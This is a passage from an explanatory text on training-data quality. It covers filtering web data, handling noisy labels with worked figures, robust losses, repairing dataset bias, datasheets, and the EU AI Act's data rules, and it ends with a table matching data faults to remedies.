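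Heavy filtering can also force developers to repeat the data that remains. The dataset of Li and colleagues has 3.8 trillion tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, which would take more than five passes through that dataset. The benefit of repetition fades after about four. A model may also handle bad text better if it has seen some in training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites work by Kenneth Li and others in which pretraining on toxic text made it easier to remove toxic behaviour afterwards.

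Mohri and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping everything. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of itself, the smallest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes, repeating the data as often as was useful, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text. The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little computing power, but it became the best for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

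In experiments that added junk documents to the training data on purpose, documents with their words in random order harmed the smallest model, but after long training most such mixtures improved a model with 330 million parameters. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Random strings did little lasting damage to large models. Random tokens did make deep models diverge in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but those tokens were scattered through clean text. A model can probably keep junk apart from the rest more easily when it comes in separate documents.

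A simple linear model offers an explanation. If good and bad text have different inputs, a model with enough capacity can give each its own components, so that neither interferes with the other. A small model has to use the same components for both.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their web source would beat training on one common filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. They extrapolate from experiments in which the required number of passes over the data grew with the size of the sample, from about one for 670 million tokens to ten for 10 billion. They expect filtering to remain important until that much computing power is available. The projection extends results from at most 10 billion tokens by a factor of 24,000, and the experiments did not include post-training or much machine-written text.

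They do not claim that false statements are harmless, since a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if that claim appears often in its training data. To see how common such text is, they searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. For each astronomy question, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. But popular myths are more common outside exam topics, so these results are weak evidence about subjects such as diets or vaccines.

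### Relabel, drop or collect more?

Developers can target individual mistakes in labelled data. If 20% of the labels in a set of 10,000 yes/no examples are flipped at random, the set is as useful as 10,000 × 0.6² = 3,600 clean examples, by the square rule from Angluin and Laird's analysis. If a method such as confident learning then flags 2,000 labels and half of them are wrong, close to the share that crowd workers confirmed in well-known test sets, it has found 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 flipped labels.

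| Action | Wrong labels afterwards | Worth in clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 3,600 |
| Collect 2,000 more examples of the same quality | 20% | 4,320 |
| Drop the 2,000 suspects | 12.5% | 4,500 |
| Have an expert relabel the suspects | 10% | 6,400 |

Relabelling the suspect examples gains nearly four times as much as collecting new examples, so it is the better choice even if an expert's label costs three times as much as a new example. Dropping the suspect examples is free but also removes 1,000 correct ones, many of which will be unusual and may be the most useful for training.

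When there is no way to identify which labels are likely to be wrong, labelling more examples is usually better than labelling the same ones repeatedly. At the same error rate, 30,000 examples with one label each are as useful as 10,800 clean ones, while 10,000 examples with three labels each, settled by majority vote, are as useful as about 6,300. Repeated labelling becomes the better choice if finding a new example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once, as with medical scans.

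A robust loss leaves the labels alone and limits the influence of wrong ones. The simplest is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. Over all n possible labels, these losses always add up to n − 1. If a share η of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the average loss is therefore

(1 − ηn/(n − 1)) × loss on the true label + η

Noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best model stays the same as long as η is below (n − 1)/n. Unlike the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, this method doesn't require knowing the error rates. But training is slower, because the loss also responds weakly to hard examples with correct labels.

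A robust loss can make patterned errors worse. When 70% of the huskies photographed in snow are labeled "wolf", the logarithmic loss trains the model to give "wolf" a probability of 70%. The robust loss is lowest when that probability is 100%, so it pushes the model toward full confidence in the wrong label.

Cleaning data therefore helps more than adding data when errors follow a pattern, when examples are scarce, or when the labels serve as an answer key. For example, correcting BIRD's faulty answer keys raised accuracy, whereas correcting the rewards gave no consistent benefit. Whether cleaning helps also depends on the model. Mohri and colleagues cite theory by Cheng, Asi and Duchi in which models that can represent how labelling errors arise do better with the uncleaned labels, while cleaning makes learning more robust for models that can't.

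### How long do repairs to bias last?

Resampling changes how often a model sees each group. If a group makes up 5% of a dataset, showing each of its examples 19 times makes it half of the training data. This can break a false association, and Hall and colleagues found no bias amplification when the data had no skew. But resampling adds no new examples of the group, and repeating mislabelled ones reinforces their errors.

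Giving a group more weight can also become less effective during training. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that weights changed a network's predictions early on but had less and less effect as training continued. Once a network fits every example, the loss is so small that multiplying it by a weight changes little. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect.

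New data can also undo the repair. If a developer balances a dataset and then adds three batches of the same size in which the group again makes up 5%, its share falls from 50% to about 16%. The developer has to rebalance after every batch or change how the data is collected.

Adding people who were missing from the training data has had larger effects. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested three companies' face-analysis systems about six months after an audit published their failures. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit did not cover had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for this group. The companies could change their models as well as their data, so the audit can't show how much the new data contributed.

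Changing the target label can fix a fault that neither method can. For example, adding health to the hospital algorithm's cost label removed most of the racial gap in illness between patients with equal scores. This result comes from a single retraining, and the gain will last only as long as the new label remains a good measure of need.

In language models, the benefit of adding examples of well-behaved AI to pretraining data lasted through ordinary post-training. Training with human feedback improved what models openly said about African Americans but did not clearly reduce their prejudice against African American English. A developer who tests only for the open form of a bias may therefore wrongly conclude that training has removed it.

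### Datasheets and the EU AI Act

Most of these repairs depend on knowing where the data came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. It would describe why and how the dataset's creators collected the data, what they removed, whom it covers, who labelled it, and which uses to avoid. A datasheet doesn't correct the data, but one that listed the label as cost rather than illness would have warned hospitals about the algorithm's main fault.

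Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for likely biases and gaps and take steps against them. The Act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if they can't detect and correct bias without it. This exception matters because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group.

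These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets later deadlines of December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Makers of general-purpose models have a lighter duty. Since August 2, 2025, they have had to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is August 2, 2027. A summary can reveal that a source is missing, but it is too coarse to expose labelling errors or a few hundred poisoned documents.

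### Matching remedies to faults

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists nine kinds of fault in training data, including low quality, redundancy and poisoning, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of data quality. The table groups faults by the repair they need.

| Fault | Remedies that reach it | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | More examples, repeated labels, robust losses, loss correction | That the true label is the most common one; error rates for loss correction |
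| Label errors tied to a recognisable feature | Expert relabelling of those examples | Which examples are affected, and their true labels |
| Wrong answer keys | Correcting the keys | The right answer to each question |
| Random grading errors | Better graders, reward correction | How often the grader errs in each direction |
| Menus, spam and garbled text | Better extraction, rules, classifiers | What useful text looks like |
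| Mass-produced copies | Duplicate removal within each snapshot | Which repetition is useful |
| Widely repeated falsehoods | Text that contradicts them, post-training on correct answers | The truth about each claim |
| Missing groups or dialects | New data from them, looser filters | Who is missing |
| A label that measures the wrong thing | A different label | What the prediction is for |
| Accurate records of past injustice | A different target or decision rule | Which differences between groups are acceptable |
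| Lost variety in machine-written text | Keeping human-written text, varied rewriting | Which text machines wrote |
| Planted documents | Checking sources, searching for triggers | Where each document came from, or what the trigger is |
| Unpredictable outcomes | More context, where it exists | What information would settle the outcome |
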